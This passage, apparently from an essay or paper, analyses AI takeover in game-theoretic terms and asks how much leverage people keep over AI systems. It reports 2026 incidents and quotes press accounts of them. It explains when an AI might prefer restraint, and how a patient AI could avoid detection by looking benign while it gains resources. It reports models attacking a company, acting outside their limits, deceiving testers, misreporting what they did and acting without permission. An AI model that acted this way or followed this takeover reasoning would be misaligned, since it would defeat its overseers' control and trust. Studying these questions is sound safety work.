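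In a fixed environment, p and k are given. In practice, people and other AIs help determine both. They lower p by guarding against a takeover, and they raise k by giving peaceful AIs more freedom, for example through the contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend. If p is already 99%, raising k from one to nine hardly changes the result. People therefore influence the AI's choice most while a takeover still has a real chance of failing.

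### What people can withhold

An AI currently needs people to make its chips, generate its electricity, maintain its buildings and decide whether to run it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a site under development in Ohio that would use about 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. The company expects the project to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term operating jobs. Without a large supply of capable robots, an AI couldn't replace these workers, even if it could predict their behavior very well.

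People also train the AI, so they can change its behavior and perhaps its goals. Players in ordinary games such as the stag hunt or the trust game lack this leverage, because they respond to each other's payoffs but can't change them. An AI with goals of its own would have good reason to avoid being changed, because the retrained model might work against those goals.

People hold this leverage jointly, and they may fail to coordinate its use. Suppose an AI needs one data centre and ten companies could each host it. The AI can't run if all ten refuse, but it loses nothing if only one does, because another will host it. Each company may therefore prefer to accept, since refusing alone would just give the business to a competitor. The leverage bound in the previous section includes everything people could do together, so it may greatly overstate the threat to an AI from people who compete with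 each other. Competition between countries causes the same difficulty. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said in September 2026 that the US would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China.

### Trading with ants

An AI that no longer needed people's help might still find that help worth trading for. When somebody suggests that an advanced AI would trade with people rather than kill them, a common reply is that "we don't trade with ants". The reply implies that ants have nothing we value, and that if they did, we could simply take it.

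Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is wrong about ants, because they could do useful work for us. They could clean crevices, keep other insects away from crops, look for leaks inside walls, and leave our houses without our having to kill them. We can't force them to do these things. From how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a million ants could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria each day. She also estimates that they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to pay them, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

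In her view, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. An AI could communicate with us, so the communication obstacle wouldn't apply. Trade also wouldn't require us to understand everything the AI thought about, since even an offer to spare people who moved out of the way would benefit both sides.

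Grace concedes that the comparison is less favourable to us in another respect, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can. But she argues that this needn't coincide with AI becoming very powerful, and she expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

Those who expect a superintelligence to have no need of humans argue that people take up land and energy that the AI could use for something else. They doubt that an AI strong enough to take control would benefit for long from keeping them around. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. But this doesn't refute their argument, because the principle doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living wage, and it assumes that neither side can just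 take what the other owns.

Suppose a plot of land can either feed one person, whose work is worth 3 a year to an AI, or power machines whose work is worth 10. If the person owns the land and the AI can't take it, they can trade. If the AI can take it at a yearly cost of c, it gets 10 − c by taking it and at most 3 by leaving the person there, so it takes the land when c is below 7. If the person's work were worth 8, the AI would take the land only when c was below 2. Being useful helps the person keep the land, but unless their work is worth more than the machines', the outcome also depends on how costly people can make it to take the land.

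People can also be useful to an AI without having any leverage over it, as when workers can't refuse to work. A saboteur may have a lot of leverage despite producing nothing. If Grace is right, an AI and humanity have something to gain from each other, so their relationship isn't zero-sum. An extra option could then leave the AI worse off, but only if people can withhold what they offer.

### The period before dominance

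Before an AI is beyond anyone's control, people who foresee what it would do with a decisive advantage can act first, as the human does in the trust game. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* allows for such a period by assuming that human-level AI arrives at least a year before AI that could take over.

An AI preparing to take over might need months of activity that people could detect. Suppose people have the same chance of discovering its preparations each month, and always stop it if they do. In the trust game, restraint is better for the AI if an attempted seizure would fail more than half the time.

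| Length of preparations | Monthly chance of discovery that makes restraint better |
|---|---|
| 3 months | above 21% |
| 12 months | above 5.6% |
| 36 months | above 1.9% |

If the AI spent a year preparing, even an overseer with only a 10% chance of noticing anything in a given month would catch it about 72% of the time, so the AI would do better to restrain itself.

This calculation helps people only if the preparations look different from the AI's ordinary work. A patient AI could behave well while companies, for their own reasons, gave it more computing power, wider access and control of more machines. The monthly chance of discovery would then be zero, because there would be no preparations to discover. People would lose their leverage by using the AI, and to prevent this they would have to respond to its growing abilities before it had done anything wrong.

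Cohen's estimates suggest that much depends on this period. His routes to human survival add up to a probability of at most 61%, and 48 percentage points of that come from people preventing anyone from deploying dangerous AI. Enforced laws account for 20 of those points. Another 15 come from a group that uses conventional weapons, spyware or AI that couldn't take over to stop everyone else, and the remaining 13 from a group that does so with an AI that could take over but was built in a safer way. These figures are deliberately generous guesses. But although Cohen thinks people would almost certainly lose to a dangerously advanced AI, he gives them a substantial chance of preventing its deployment.

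### Rival AIs

The last of these routes requires a second AI. A person who can't outwit an AI may still be able to help build another one that can. This gives people some leverage even over a system that is better than them at everything, until it can stop them from building rivals. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), an earlier paper Cohen co-wrote, describes an AI that secures its dominance by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it", and explains in brackets that the threats are people. Such an AI would be very dangerous, but it would have this motive only because people could still affect it.

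A rival AI that already exists would be a strategic player even if people were not. Suppose A and B are equally capable AI systems and people can do nothing to either. If A gains the ability to seize what B controls, B may restrict A, as the human does in the trust game, so the fixed-environment assumption is false for A.

However, this may not protect people. Suppose A could also learn how to take over farmland that people need and B doesn't want. B has no reason to respond, so A gets the full benefit of the new option. A would have reason to give it up only if it alarmed B as well as people. B's leverage protects people only if B cares what happens to them or needs something from them. The two AIs might also agree to divide the world between them.

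In Tarsney's terms, a world with several AIs of similar capability is multipolar, so the usefulness of power predicts less about what each AI will do. It might still predict what a coalition would do. If the AIs could bind themselves to a common plan, nobody outside the coalition would have much leverage over it, and the results for a single agent would apply to the coalition as a whole.

### How developers responded in 2026

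Events in 2026 tested people's leverage over existing systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

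In September, another model in training acted outside its limits, and OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to Condon, it said that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" in future. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

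Both pauses were responses to something AI systems had already done, so an MDP could represent them by recording the incidents in the state, as with the guard who reacts when an agent tries to enter the far wing. But OpenAI also restricted a model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, applied its strictest security standards to all work involving the model, and kept many of Astra's jobs paused until they met those standards. OpenAI was already on alert because of Hugging Face, but it added these restrictions because of its assessment of Astra's abilities. In the earlier notation, this is a response to a larger menu, r(B).

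OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, in response to the model's policy. It had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

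OpenAI withheld the model before the public had used it, because it took the model's behaviour in tests as evidence of what the model would do for millions of users. An MDP that began on release day would have no state recording that reason. One could add the test results to the state, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes do with the follower's questions, but then the transition probabilities would have to describe how developers respond to those results. The fixed-environment assumption therefore fails for AI release decisions in the same way as for Bell and colleagues' self-driving cars, whose known caution changes how other people drive.

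Developers have leverage over current systems, and sometimes use it even when this is expensive. OpenAI has also said it will slow or stop the development or deployment of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But none of this shows that the systems take that leverage into account, as the AI in the trust game does. Nobody has shown that Astra would have avoided gaining cyber skills if it had foreseen the extra monitoring, or that it had any choice.

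Human leverage also depends on people noticing what a system does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, later found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have kept hundreds of agent actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Public evidence about human control consists mostly of cases that somebody noticed, so it probably overstates how often people notice.

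Even a complete record of these events couldn't settle what would happen with a superhuman AI, because both sides would have expected people to be able to stop the systems of 2026. Those systems run on their developers' computers and still need a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A superhuman AI might need no such help, and it might recognize a release test and behave well until the test was over.

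Tracking people's leverage over AI systems as the systems improve would give more informative evidence. Useful measures would include how much work the systems could continue if people stopped helping them, how quickly people could shut them down, and how often tests before release predicted what the systems did afterwards. A shorter shutdown time would suggest that people were keeping up in one respect, even while the systems came to need them less.

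People's leverage may also come to depend on other AI systems. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences before it resumed training in October. It expects that models will soon do most of its security work, "including defending against other models". If a superhuman AI could defeat any unaided human response, people's remaining leverage would depend on whether the AI systems guarding it were able and willing to stop it.
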